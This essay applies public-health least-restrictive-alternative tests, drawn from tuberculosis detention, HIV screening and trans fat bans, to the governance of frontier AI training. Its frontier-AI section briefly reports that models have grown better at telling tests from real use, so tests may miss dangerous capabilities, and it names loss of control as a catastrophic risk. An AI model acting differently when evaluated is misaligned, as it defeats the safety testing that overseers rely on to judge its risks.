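# Least-restrictive-alternative requirements in public-health ethics and law as a model for AI risk

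## What a least-restrictive-alternative test asks

A least-restrictive-alternative test is a rule for deciding when one party may restrict another's liberty for a wider good. The party seeking to impose the restriction must show that no milder measure would achieve the same goal as well. Courts and public-health officials apply such tests to quarantines, compulsory treatment and other measures against infectious disease.

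Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that spreads through the air. Drugs cure most patients, but treatment takes months, and a patient who stops halfway may stay infectious or develop a drug-resistant strain. To get patients to finish, a health department can pay them to keep taking the drugs or lock them in a hospital until they are done. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, use this example to argue that, other things being equal, incentives take priority over detention. Anyone who favours detention bears the burden of proof, so inconclusive evidence is not enough to justify it.

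### The four questions

That verdict depends on four questions, which recur in different wording wherever such tests are used. Is the aim legitimate? Will the measure work? Would a less restrictive measure work as well? Do the benefits justify the burdens?

Stopping a patient from infecting other people is a legitimate aim on almost any view. In The Hastings Center's *Public Health Ethics and Law*, the lawyers Lawrence Gostin and Lindsay Wiley observe that even advocates of a minimal state accept disease controls that limit liberty, at least in an emergency such as an Ebola outbreak. Such advocates accept these controls because of the harm principle, which leaves competent adults free to act as they like unless they put others at risk. Detaining patients purely for their own good is far more controversial, and detaining them as punishment for missed appointments has no legitimate aim.

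The effectiveness condition requires that a measure be likely to achieve its goal, and even detention may not meet it. In the early 1990s, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that in New York City's early experience, committing patients to hospital did not ensure a cure, and that commitment for less than the full course of drugs might not work. In South Carolina, 96.6 percent of patients completed treatment in 1991, compared with 79 percent nationally in 1990. The CDC concluded from South Carolina's record that approaches other than detention can treat most patients who chronically skip their drugs, at reasonable cost.

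Necessity requires that no less burdensome option would achieve the same end equally well. Records from New York City bear on whether detaining tuberculosis (TB) patients met this condition. After the city gave its health commissioner new powers over patients who would not keep to treatment, Gasner, Maw and colleagues (1999), in *The use of legal action in New York City to ensure treatment*, reviewed the records for April 1993 to April 1995. The commissioner issued orders for fewer than 4 percent of more than 8,000 TB patients, and 83 percent of homeless patients needed no order. Of the 304 people under orders, 150 had to take their drugs while a health worker watched (directly observed therapy), and 139 had to go into detention. The typical patient under orders had already been in hospital for TB three times and had once left against medical advice. Gasner and colleagues concluded that compulsory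 observation, which leaves people at liberty, was often effective. Their records cannot show how many of the 139 would have finished treatment at home.

Whether money would have worked as well as detention is a separate empirical question, and the evidence is uneven. A 2019 cohort study, *Evaluation of a social protection policy on tuberculosis treatment outcomes*, followed patients in a public programme that paid people monthly if they kept up their treatment. After adjustment for age, income, schooling and other differences, patients registered for the payments were less than half as likely to leave treatment incomplete. But a health professional had to start each registration, so staff may have signed up the patients they already expected to do well. In rural Uganda, *One dollar incentive improves tuberculosis treatment outcomes in programmatic settings* (2021) reported successful treatment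 for 70.0 percent of 60 patients in the incentive group and 59.2 percent of 120 others. Chance could explain that gap, and fewer than half of the incentive group received all four payments. Neither study shows that cash can replace detention, because both concern ordinary patients and detention is for the few with whom everything else has failed.

Childress and colleagues think that in many contexts officials need not try the milder measure first; a good-faith belief that coercion is necessary, supported by reasons, is enough. The World Health Organization (WHO) is stricter. In its 2017 guidance, it tells governments to exhaust all options for helping TB patients keep to treatment before isolating them. At least one US state law, included in a CDC list of state TB legislation, requires a treatment plan for each patient, with the goal of cure "by the least restrictive means".

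Even when nothing but detention will work for a particular patient, proportionality can still rule it out, because the expected benefit must outweigh the moral objections. In New York, the median detention lasted 3 weeks for infectious patients and 28 weeks for patients who were not infectious. The short stays protected people nearby from immediate infection, while the benefit of the long ones lay in preventing a later relapse or resistant strain. Half a year of detention is a lot to impose on someone for a much less certain benefit.

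Judging proportionality means weighing a measure's benefits against its harms, which in effect compares it with doing nothing, while judging necessity means comparing it with the alternatives. Detaining every TB patient in a city might do more good than harm and still be wrong, because paying them would have done the same good. The alternative must also work equally well. If incentives take a year to work and detention works at once, preventing that year's infections is a foregone benefit, meaning good lost because a weaker or slower measure replaced an effective one. Incentives are then no longer an equal alternative, and someone has to decide whether the liberty they preserve is worth the extra infections.

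### Isolation and quarantine

According to the US health department (HHS) page *What is the difference between isolation and quarantine?*, isolation separates people who are sick with a contagious disease from people who are not. Quarantine separates people who were exposed to one, and restricts their movement, to see whether they become sick. Detaining an infectious TB patient is therefore isolation, but New York's long detentions of noninfectious patients fit neither definition well.

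Someone in quarantine may never have caught the disease. If officials quarantine a hundred contacts to stop three carriers, they also confine ninety-seven uninfected people. Whether this is justified depends on the odds of infection and on whether a less restrictive measure, such as daily testing, would find the same three carriers.

US law also separates confinement from treatment. *Everything is Tuberculosis* (Hodge, 2025) explains that Supreme Court rulings stop governments from forcing treatment on most adults, but states may isolate or detain TB patients in rare cases where they refuse or fail to complete treatment. Courts typically uphold the detention if the state has respected safeguards such as notice, a hearing and a right to counsel.

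### Where such tests apply

Public-health ethics is the study of what may be done to protect the health of whole populations. Childress and colleagues make necessity one of its five conditions for overriding liberty and other moral claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* links the demand for justification to the field's heavy reliance on government power.

In US constitutional law, a government that restricts a fundamental liberty must show a compelling interest and adopt the least restrictive alternative, a standard called strict scrutiny.

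In human-rights law, all four questions appear in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), on freedom of movement. A restriction must serve a permitted purpose such as public health, be appropriate to that purpose, be "the least intrusive instrument amongst those which might achieve the desired result", and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The committee calls the last three requirements together the "principle of proportionality". Some courts also use the term this way, so "proportionality" can mean either the final weighing or most of the test.

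In research ethics, scientists have to keep the risks to their volunteers as low as a sound study allows.

When an experiment could make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, US reviewers ask whether a safer method would answer the same question.

Judges and public-health ethicists ask these questions of a state that restricts people, while research reviewers ask them of people who expose others to risk. In AI policy, they could be asked of both kinds of party.

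### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer. A narrow system does one task or serves one field. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also counts the leading specialised models as frontier AI. The stricter definition is more convenient here because a specialised system is one candidate for the less risky alternative.

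By November 2026, these models do much more than answer questions. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, describes agents that plan and carry out long series of tasks with little human intervention. Some models match or exceed human scores on certain kinds of test, but they are still not reliable enough on complex real-world tasks.

The same body defines catastrophic and existential risks as widespread, hard-to-reverse consequences that could threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. One main worry is that people might use AI to build weapons. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The other main worry is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear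 way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. They also noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability. Nine months later, the World Internet Conference still said the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe were not well enough understood.

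Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Officials face a similar problem when they must order a quarantine before anyone knows who is infected.

### The argument that AI would reduce other dangers

One reason to build AI despite such risks is its everyday benefits; Bengio and colleagues mention healthcare, scientific research and education. A more ambitious argument is that AI would make the world safer on balance. Humanity already faces pandemics, wars and climate change, and a sufficiently capable AI might design vaccines within days or find cheap clean energy. It might therefore remove more danger than it added.

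Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this century, and that frontier AI would cut this to 4 percent but add a 3 percent chance of its own. Adding the chances, which is close enough for small numbers, gives a total of about 7 percent with frontier AI and 10 percent without it, so on these figures building it would reduce the total risk.

But that calculation compares frontier AI only with doing nothing. Suppose a set of narrow systems, for uses such as vaccine design and disease surveillance, would also cut the other dangers to 4 percent but add only half a point of risk, for a total of 4.5 percent. Frontier AI may still be proportionate, since it beats doing nothing, but it is not necessary, because the narrow systems would give people the same protection at less risk. A health officer makes the same mistake by locking up a patient who would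 have taken the drugs in exchange for a few dollars a week.

Defenders of frontier AI can answer that the narrow systems would be less effective against the other dangers. If they cut those dangers only to 6 percent, the strict necessity test no longer excludes frontier AI, because the narrow systems are not an equally effective means to that end. The proportionality test then weighs two more points of protection against two and a half more points of risk from AI. Much also depends on how one states the aim. Frontier AI is the more effective means if the aim is to reduce the danger from pandemics and war, but the narrow systems are better if the aim is to reduce the total danger, which would be 6.5 percent with them and 7 percent with frontier AI.

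Nobody has measurements to replace these numbers, but the point about structure holds without them. A benefit is an end, and there may be other means to it, including a slower schedule with more testing. A developer who justifies the risk by the benefit must therefore also claim that the risk is necessary, because building risky AI is the only way to get the benefit or the least risky one.

### Earlier proposals to borrow from public health

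Scholars had already applied public-health ideas to AI governance, but for other purposes. Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, proposed four borrowings. The first was harm reduction, the idea that a workable improvement may be preferable to an ideal solution blocked by practical obstacles. Schmit used it to argue for starting with voluntary standards, or "soft law", because statutes lag behind the technology. Regulators could later reward firms that comply, much as US regulators rely on private accreditation of hospitals. The second was research on the social causes of ill health, which would help policymakers judge how much harm a biased model does. The third was public-health ethics, which would guide decisions when individual privacy conflicts with socially useful data. The fourth was One Health, which treats the health of humans, animals and the environment as connected. Schmit used it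 to warn against separate AI rules for each sector. In *Science* the year before, Schmit and co-authors had suggested writing voluntary standards into the licence terms of AI products.

Schmit wanted to fill a real gap. A review of 638 soft-law frameworks for AI had found 78 themes, of which five concerned health and none concerned public health. But Schmit favoured soft law because it adapts quickly, not because it restricts developers less. The proposal does not require regulators to show why a milder rule would fail, or developers to show why a safer system would not suffice. Schmit gives existential risk half a sentence before turning to slower harms such as widening health inequities.

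## Necessity and least infringement in public-health ethics

Schmit did not take up the part of public-health ethics that governs when officials may override people's liberty. Childress and colleagues wrote their framework for that purpose. They start from nine "general moral considerations", which include producing benefits, fairness, liberty, privacy, keeping promises and maintaining trust. None of the nine is absolute, and none always outranks another. A rule that health always comes before privacy, or that liberty always comes before health, strikes them as implausible. Where protecting health would infringe one of the other considerations, they allow it on five conditions:

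1. Effectiveness: the infringement will probably protect public health.
2. Proportionality: the probable health benefits outweigh the infringement, counting all good and bad effects.
3. Necessity: the policy is necessary to reach the health goal. The fact that it infringes something gives officials a strong reason to look for a less troubling alternative.
4. Least infringement: officials keep the infringement as small as the goal allows. They seek the least restrictive policy where autonomy is at stake and the least intrusive one where privacy is.
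5. Public justification: officials explain the infringement to the people it affects, in terms those people could in principle accept.

The group disagreed about the necessity condition, and some members thought the word "necessity" was too strong. The group kept the condition because a test based only on effectiveness and proportionality would be purely utilitarian and would not favor gentler policies.

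### Screening for HIV

Their worked example is a screening programme. Officials must decide whether to test everyone or a selected group, and whether people may refuse. The conditions favour selective over universal testing, and voluntary over compulsory testing, when the less restrictive option will reach the goal. Screening a whole society for HIV fails the conditions whether or not people may refuse, while compulsory testing of donated blood and organs easily meets them.

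HIV testing of pregnant women was the hard case. Some people called for compulsory testing, especially in "high risk" communities, when doctors had no effective treatment for HIV and no known way to stop a mother from passing it to her baby. Childress and colleagues judge that this proposal failed all of their conditions. The case for some kind of screening grew stronger once researchers found that the drug zidovudine could interrupt transmission, because doctors could then act on a positive test to protect the baby. Compulsory testing in high-risk communities would have been more efficient, but offering a voluntary test to all pregnant women better served liberty, privacy and justice.

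The two preferences conflicted in that choice, because the compulsory programme was selective and the voluntary one universal. Compulsion also singled out particular communities for a stigmatised disease, which counts against it on grounds of justice as well as liberty. A rule that considered only restrictions on liberty would leave out the objection from justice.

### One condition or two

Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that the framework lists a single condition twice.

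A necessity requirement must concern a policy's moral drawbacks and whether officials could avoid them. It cannot require that nothing else could reach the goal, because officials with two workable policies could then use neither. For example, paying tuberculosis patients to finish treatment would not be necessary, because the state could detain them instead, and detention would not be necessary either, because the state could pay them.

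Necessity and least infringement are equivalent if the moral burdens of policies can be compared. Let E be how far a policy achieves the goal and C its total moral burden. Policy A is necessary if there is no policy B with E(B) = E(A) and C(B) < C(A). Policy A is least infringing if C(A) ≤ C(B) for every policy B with E(B) = E(A). If nobody can say whether a certain loss of privacy is worse than a certain loss of liberty, two equally effective policies that impose those losses might both be necessary without either being least infringing.

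Childress and colleagues had hinted at a way to distinguish necessity from least infringement when they wrote that a coercive measure must be "necessary in degree as well as in kind". Necessity would then apply to the kind of policy, such as a tax rather than a ban, and least infringement to its strength, such as the tax rate. Allen and Selgelid think this fails because there is no sharp line between kinds of policy. A tax of 1,000,000 percent would raise the price of a $3 drink to about $30,000, which would be a ban for nearly everyone.

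A milder kind of policy can also be the worse policy. A 20 percent tax on large sugary drinks that applied only in the poorest areas would restrict choice less than a nationwide ban, but its whole burden would fall on the people who are worst off. If both prevented the same amount of obesity, the ban might be less objectionable overall. An official who had to choose the mildest kind of policy first would reject the ban before making that comparison.

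Listing the same condition twice is logically harmless, but it can cause confusion, and Allen and Selgelid find a good deal of it in a dispute over cooking fat. They suggest that the habit may come from the Siracusa Principles, a 1984 human-rights text in which the two requirements differ.

### The dispute over trans fats

Trans fats raise the risk of heart disease, and by 2010 numerous state and local governments in the United States had banned artificial trans fats in restaurant food. In *Trans Fat Bans and Human Freedom*, Resnik (2010) argued that governments should ban a type of food only if substantial scientific evidence supports the ban and education and labelling are likely to be ineffective. Resnik warned that bans that did not meet these conditions might lead to wider state control of diet and interfere with cultural and religious traditions. Applying the five conditions, Resnik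 granted that the trans fat bans might be effective, proportionate and publicly justified, but argued that they might still fail necessity and least infringement because education combined with compulsory labelling might work equally well. Resnik acknowledged that whether it would was an open empirical question.

James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied in the same journal that Resnik had considered only liberty. They argued that waiting to see whether labels worked would very probably lead to deaths, and that Resnik had given no reason to think those deaths morally less serious than the loss of freedom. They also argued that if officials use the least-restrictive-alternative requirement only to choose among policies that already offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, it is a tie-breaker and cannot play the role Resnik wanted. If officials use it for more than breaking ties, they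 count liberty twice, because they have already weighed it in judging proportionality and necessity.

Allen and Selgelid agree that Resnik wrongly reduced least infringement to liberty, but they reject both halves of the dilemma. Double counting would be a problem if the framework added up scores, but each condition is pass or fail. A houseplant, for example, dies if it gets too little water, too much water or too little sunlight. Two of those conditions concern water and only one concerns sunlight, but that does not give water too much weight.

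Suppose two policies are equally effective and their moral infringements are equally serious, but one infringes liberty and the other justice. The least-infringement condition favours neither, because it covers all moral considerations, including justice. Choosing the second policy because it spares liberty would therefore be arbitrary.

This defence suits Childress and colleagues better than Resnik, whose version counts only freedom and would break the tie in freedom's favour. It also relies on the conditions being pass or fail, which Allen and Selgelid themselves want to give up. They would rather grade policies by how far they are effective, proportionate, least infringing and publicly justified, so that strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. If officials add up these grades, a policy that reduces liberty will lose marks on both its proportionality grade and its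 least-infringement grade, which revives Wilson and Dawson's complaint about double counting.

### Infringement costs and foregone benefits

Wilson and Dawson take necessity to require the policy with the best balance of moral benefits over moral costs. Allen and Selgelid respond with a hypothetical example in which the best policy depends on how that balance is calculated. An education campaign yields 10 units of benefit for 1 of cost, and a quarantine yields 20 for 10. Education has the higher ratio of benefit to cost (10 versus 2), but quarantine has the slightly higher net benefit (10 versus 9).

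The necessity condition does not use either sum. Quarantine does twice as much good, so the two policies are not equally effective and the condition does not rank them. If a mask rule also yielded 20 units of benefit but imposed a burden of only 6, quarantine would fail the condition.

Allen and Selgelid distinguish infringement costs, which a policy causes when officials carry it out, from foregone benefits, such as the lives that Wilson and Dawson feared would be lost while officials waited. If choosing education over quarantine saves 9 units of cost and gives up 10 of benefit, those 10 units are a foregone benefit. Necessity leaves foregone benefits out because it compares only equally effective policies, and switching between those gives up no benefit.

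Both policies in the example pass the test. Each does more good than harm, and (leaving the mask rule aside) no alternative provides the same benefit with less harm. The framework therefore permits either, and officials who want to choose between them must also judge whether 10 more units of benefit are worth 9 more units of harm.

Later work suggests that labelling is less effective than a full ban on trans fats. In a model of the English diet, *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* (2015) estimated that a total ban on industrial trans fats in processed food could halve people's intake of trans fats. Better labelling, combined with voluntary changes by manufacturers, could achieve at most half that reduction. The poorest households would gain little if mainly richer shoppers heeded the labels. The review *Proactive prevention* (2020) also ranks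 legislation above dietary counselling, labelling and voluntary reformulation, although it compares single measures and Resnik had a combination in mind.

But the American bans Resnik discussed covered restaurants. Under one set of assumptions in the English model, a restaurant ban had about 40 percent of the effect of a full ban for the richest households and 20 percent for the poorest, which is less than the best-case effect of labelling. Resnik's objection looks weak against a full ban but may still hold against the bans governments had passed.

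Officials often have to decide before such evidence exists. Allen and Selgelid object to placing the burden of proof on whoever favours coercion, because delay needs a justification too.

### One measure for one subgoal

Officials can usually combine policies. In an epidemic, a health department can quarantine people and also supply more medicine. Suppose the two policies would protect public health equally well, and only the least infringing way to reach that goal is permissible. Because supplying medicine infringes less, quarantine would then be impermissible, even if doing both would save more lives than either policy alone.

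Allen and Selgelid avoid this result by separating a policy's goal from its subgoal. Quarantine and the medicine both aim to protect health, but the subgoal of quarantine is to stop the disease spreading, while the subgoal of the medicine is to reduce harm to people who already have it. Because the subgoals differ, each policy adds something to the other. Allen and Selgelid would therefore apply least infringement only where officials will use a single measure to achieve a particular subgoal.

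Much then depends on how someone describes the subgoal. If it is to stop the disease spreading, masks, testing and quarantine are alternatives to one another. If it is to keep exposed people away from everyone else, quarantine has almost no alternatives and passes easily. Allen and Selgelid treat two measures as sharing a subgoal only if they aim at exactly the same state of affairs, and this strict standard makes it easy to exclude alternatives by describing the subgoal narrowly.

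### What makes one policy more restrictive than another

Even when liberty is the only concern, officials need a way to tell which policy infringes it least. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, contrasts two ways to do this. On the quantitative reading, the least restrictive measure leaves people the most options, so a rule that keeps an infected person away from work is less restrictive than one that also forbids visits to friends. On the qualitative reading, the least restrictive measure best protects the freedoms people have most reason to value.

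Byskov finds the quantitative reading in the "intervention ladder" of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. At the bottom, officials do nothing or monitor the situation. Further up, they inform people, then offer incentives, then impose penalties, and at the top they eliminate choice. Each step up needs a stronger justification.

Counting options ignores values other than freedom, though Byskov concedes that an "other things being equal" clause solves this. A more serious problem is that some interventions add options. Subsidies sit partway up the ladder as a form of influence, yet people who could not afford a vaccine are freer once the state subsidises it. Options also differ in worth, since losing the freedom to care for one's children is much worse than losing the choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid.

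Byskov's own version draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures freedom by what people are really able to do and be. How restrictive a policy is therefore varies from person to person. Isolation restricts a disabled person who relies on relatives for care more than someone who can manage alone, unless officials arrange other care.

The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which freedoms are valuable. Byskov thinks a ban on sugary drinks in public institutions might be acceptable because buying one is not a valuable choice in itself. Resnik worried about officials making this kind of judgment about food.

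Policies are harder to compare when they restrict different numbers of people. In *Antimicrobial Resistance, One Health Interventions and the Least Restrictive Alternative Principle*, Fumagalli (2024) compares compulsory masks on public transport with the forced isolation of a few infected people, assuming both work equally well. If officials add up everyone's restrictions, the mask rule is more restrictive because it applies to so many people. Fumagalli finds this implausible and would judge a policy by its effect on the individuals it restricts most. That standard gives a sensible answer about masks, but it also implies that isolating ten thousand people is no more restrictive than isolating ten.

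A policy's coerciveness is also a poor guide to how demanding it is. *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics* (2019) gives the example of a government that threatens heavy penalties to make people accept a vaccination, which is a very small burden.

### Saghai's case for dropping the principle

Saghai (2014), in *Radically questioning the principle of the least restrictive alternative*, would abandon the principle. The argument began with a hospital example by the bioethicist Nir Eyal. Trainee doctors have lower success rates than fully trained ones, but they need to practise on patients. A hospital could assign them by default and give a trained doctor to any patient who insists. Or it could assign them by lottery and tell patients who refuse that they must seek care elsewhere. The default is less restrictive, but it works partly because many patients are too embarrassed to insist. Eyal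 therefore preferred the lottery and concluded that the principle was wrong.

Saghai replied that most public-health ethicists hold a more careful version of the principle, which applies only when two options are equal in every other morally relevant respect. The options in the example also differ in how much embarrassment they cause, so the example does not refute this version. But it suggests that this version is of little use, because real policies almost never differ in liberty alone. The default also favours confident patients who know how hospitals work, and the lottery may leave people frustrated.

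In *Nudge, embarrassment, and restriction*, Eyal (2015) answered that the clause covers only factors independent of the policy, which excludes shame the policy itself causes.

Part of this objection does not apply to least infringement. Under that principle, embarrassment, unfairness and lost liberty all count against an option, so the options have to be equal only in effectiveness. But someone then has to weigh unfairness against lost liberty, a difficult judgment that others can easily dispute.

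Saghai also argues that ethicists apply the least-restrictive-alternative rule too broadly. The rule comes from strict scrutiny, a legal test that protects only fundamental liberties. These include freedom of movement, so officials should have to look for alternatives before they impose a quarantine, but they don't include selling soft drinks in extra-large cups. Saghai thinks it unreasonable to make officials consider every feasible alternative before they regulate cup sizes, especially as the least restrictive option may be harder or more expensive to carry out. Eyal replied that the principle applies only when other things are equal, which already excludes options that differ in cost or difficulty. That is logically fair, but it adds to Saghai's first complaint, that the principle applies to few cases.

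### Ethics cover during COVID-19

Schüklenk (2024), in *Public Health, Public Health Ethics Principlism, and Good Governance*, makes a more practical criticism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, advisory bodies published long, unranked lists of ethical principles, which Schüklenk argues provided "ethics cover" for policies that governments had not justified. British Columbia's framework had eight principles, including utility, cultural safety, proportionality and the least coercive and restrictive means. Officials had to explain which principles they had put first, but the framework contained no standard for judging those choices.

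Ontario closed its provincial parks, which made it illegal even to cycle alone on an empty trail. That policy fails the effectiveness condition, since the virus spread mainly in crowded indoor places. School closures, which lasted one to two years in many countries, are a harder case. Governments closed schools mainly to protect older and more vulnerable people. According to Schüklenk, they never showed that closures were the most effective way to do so, or how many lives closures would have to save to justify the harm to children. Germany's education minister later reported that 65 percent of pupils had not made up the learning they lost. Schüklenk admits that it is hard to prove that pandemic policies caused such harms.

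None of this is an argument against requiring least infringement. Schüklenk endorses the condition and faults governments for making no effort to show that they had met it. The public-justification condition of Childress and colleagues would have required much of the explanation that Schüklenk finds missing. However, the criticism does apply to how their framework weighs moral considerations. They do not believe that any algorithm could resolve all conflicts between these considerations, and they leave the weights to be settled case by case, which allows an official with a policy already in mind to choose weights that favour it.

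### Unequal alternatives outside health

Considering only equally effective options causes problems in other fields too. In *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, Turner (2025) argues that it is wrong to continue a harmful practice once an affordable, accessible, "functionally equivalent" and less harmful alternative exists. Seat belts are an easy case, because driving with one is almost the same as driving without. Meat is harder because it is less clear what counts as its function. If the function of a burger is to nourish people, a veggie burger with the same nutrients is equivalent. If taste and texture are part of the function, the veggie burger may not be equivalent, in which case the principle does not rule out eating factory-farmed meat.

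Turner's remedy is a sliding scale. The worse the harm from the existing practice, and the more of it the alternative would prevent, the less equivalent the alternative has to be. Turner also sets a threshold, so the principle does not apply where the harm is slight.

Some public-health ethicists had already relaxed the strict rule that a less restrictive alternative must be equally effective. Nancy Kass, one of Childress's co-authors, wrote in an earlier framework that officials must choose the option with fewer moral risks "assuming benefits are not significantly reduced". Suppose a quarantine yields 20 units of benefit and 10 of burden, while a new measure yields 19 of benefit and 2 of burden. The strict rule would not require officials to replace the quarantine, because the new measure is slightly less effective, but Kass's rule probably would. Persad's wording for public-health agencies,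 which Fumagalli quotes alongside Kass's, is closer to the strict rule, since an agency need not adopt any policy that protects the public less well.

In AI policy, two options will seldom be equally effective, so both developers and regulators can avoid the strict rule. Developers of frontier AI can argue that narrow systems would achieve less, and a regulator who wants to ban a class of models can usually name some danger that licensing would leave in place. Even a small difference in effectiveness is enough, however great the risk to the public or the burden on developers.

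Kass's wording would block that move, but someone would then have to say how large a loss of benefit is significant. On Turner's sliding scale, the answer depends on how much harm is at stake, so judging necessity already involves some of the weighing that belongs to proportionality. Applying the test to AI this way requires estimating how much less the milder option would achieve and how much harm it would avoid, neither of which the strict rule requires.

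## Whose act must be justified, the rule or the risk

Before making these estimates, someone has to decide which act must be justified. Resnik, Wilson and Dawson all took it to be the trans fat ban. They could instead have asked whether restaurants were justified in cooking with trans fats when other fats were available. The choice matters more for frontier AI, because people can't avoid a catastrophe the way diners can avoid a restaurant.

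Childress and colleagues wrote their five conditions for public-health officials, so applying them to a private company that creates a risk extends their purpose. The extension is natural because their list of moral considerations includes both avoiding and preventing harm, which a company infringes when it endangers people, and respecting liberty, which a regulator infringes when it forbids a project.

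### The five conditions applied twice

In a training run, a developer uses a long computation to turn data into a working model. The largest runs produce frontier AI. Suppose a government proposes to require companies to get a licence before starting a large run. The table shows the conditions applied to the licensing law and to a training run.

| Condition | Licensing law (infringes the developer's liberty) | Training run (exposes the public to risk) |
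|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Licensing will probably make a catastrophe less likely. | The run will probably produce the promised benefit. |
| Proportionality | The reduction in risk outweighs the lost liberty, expense and delay. | The benefit outweighs the chance of catastrophe. |
| Necessity | No milder rule, such as compulsory reporting, would reduce the risk as much. | No safer project, such as a set of narrow systems, would bring the same benefit. |
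| Least infringement | The licence covers no more runs, and sets no more conditions, than the aim requires. | The run is no larger or faster than the benefit requires, and the developer adds every safeguard that costs none of it. |
| Public justification | Officials give developers reasons they could in principle accept. | Developers give the public reasons it could in principle accept. |

The search for a milder option has opposite effects on training depending on whether the law or the training run must be justified. A milder law usually allows more training or allows it earlier, while a milder training run is smaller, slower or more specialised.

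Suppose the evidence is too poor for officials to show that compulsory reporting would prevent fewer catastrophes than a licence, or for the developer to show that narrow systems would yield fewer medicines than a general one. If whoever acts must show that the act is necessary, the licensing law and the training run both fail. We would therefore allow the run if we tested only the law, and forbid it if we tested only the run.

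It might be wrong for a company to train a model and also wrong for the state to stop it, just as it is wrong to break a promise to a friend and would be wrong to outlaw doing so. But this would be an odd conclusion in the company's case, where the wrong is endangering strangers, because preventing such wrongs is one of the main reasons for having a state.

### Arguments about where to start

The usual argument for testing the law is that liberty is the default. People may do as they like until someone gives a good reason to stop them, and they need not first answer every possible worry. But people who would rather not run the risk also have liberties, which a catastrophe could end. It is also unclear how much liberty requiring a licence would take away, since running a data centre for months looks more like commerce than like the fundamental liberties to which Saghai would confine the test.

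The harm principle limits the default. Childress and colleagues take from John Stuart Mill the idea of "other-regarding" conduct, which affects other people adversely and directly, without their free and informed consent. They hold that society may use coercion to prevent such conduct from putting others at serious risk, even if the person responsible is not acting voluntarily. If the other adults affected have accepted the risk, the conduct is not other-regarding. A developer's staff may have accepted the risks of frontier AI, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill have not.

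Developers can base an objection on the word "directly", because if a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the harm comes through someone else's crime. Loss of control would involve no such intermediary. Childress and colleagues also warn against stretching the category. Supporters of motorcycle helmet laws can point to the costs to society and the distress of rescue squads, but by that reasoning almost no conduct is purely private. The effects on others must be significant enough to override liberty, so a remote chance of disaster is not enough by itself.

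Even where the harm principle applies, it only permits the state to restrict a dangerous activity and does not oblige the person doing it to satisfy all five conditions. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk, but nobody has to prove that a drive for pleasure is necessary. Requiring a developer to prove necessity is reasonable only if the risk is far greater than that of ordinary driving.

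Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but this distinction does not show whether the law or the training run must be justified, because it gives both the state and the developer a reason to hold back. A state that forbids a training run restricts the developer, while a state that does nothing only allows a risk that someone else creates. The same reasoning applies to the developer, who would create a risk by training a dangerous model but, by holding back, would only allow diseases that the model might have cured.

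It does affect how seriously one should take the benefits lost to licensing. Someone who blocks an ambulance harms the patient inside, and an official who delays a life-saving model may be doing something similar. But a speeding ambulance also endangers other road users, so its driver has to follow rules that protect them. A government is also more than a bystander when it fails to act. Childress and colleagues quote Gostin's view that its role compels it "to act affirmatively to promote the health of the people".

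A different argument starts from state power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people think that government interventions especially need moral justification. States, unlike companies, have police and prisons. Childress and colleagues add that private groups often have more freedom than governments to pursue public health, because they do not have to justify themselves to the political public. These groups must still respect autonomy and disclose conflicts of interest.

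A developer might claim the same freedom. But coercion is troubling partly because people cannot escape it, and they could not opt out of an engineered pandemic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some classical liberals, who want a narrow role for the state in public health, still accept government action to produce public goods such as herd immunity. Protection from an AI catastrophe would also be a public good, since protecting one person would not leave less protection for others, and nobody could exclude people who had not paid for it.

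Those who think the training run must be justified, rather than the licence, reply that losses should not be measured from a position in which someone is already endangering others. A licence takes something from developers if the baseline is a world in which they train freely. But if the baseline is a world in which nobody has added a new danger, the training run takes something from the public and the licence restores it. On this second view, licensing barely infringes developers' liberty, because they never had a right to impose the risk. Each view assumes the conclusion it is meant to support, so it helps to consider someone who clearly has a claim to liberty and also endangers others.

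### The infectious traveller

Suppose someone with infectious tuberculosis wants to take a long flight, and a health officer is considering an isolation order. The order has to meet the five conditions, and a milder measure might do, such as postponing the flight until treatment has made the patient non-infectious. But one can also test the traveller's decision to board by asking whether a less risky alternative would serve the same purpose. The traveller could postpone a holiday but not a funeral, though attending the funeral by video might be an acceptable substitute.

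It seems wrong for the traveller to board even if no officer has noticed the infection, so the risk needs justifying as well as the order. But if endangering others cancelled a person's claim to liberty, officials could detain the traveller for a year when a month would be enough. Even patients whom US states may lawfully detain are entitled to safeguards such as a hearing and a lawyer. The strong form of the baseline argument is therefore wrong. Being a danger to others weakens a person's claim to be left alone, but the state must still choose the mildest order that works.

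Like the traveller, a frontier developer is a private party whose plans put others at risk. But the developer has a weaker claim to be left alone, because it chooses to build the model, whereas the traveller caught tuberculosis involuntarily. Isolation also physically confines a person, while a licence leaves the company's staff free to go home and to work on other products.

Uncertainty about the danger helps the developer's case somewhat. Laboratory tests can usually show whether a patient has tuberculosis, but tests of an AI model may miss a dangerous capability or leave its importance unclear. The developer is therefore more like someone who has been exposed to tuberculosis than a confirmed patient, and officials should quarantine an exposed person only if the odds of infection are high enough.

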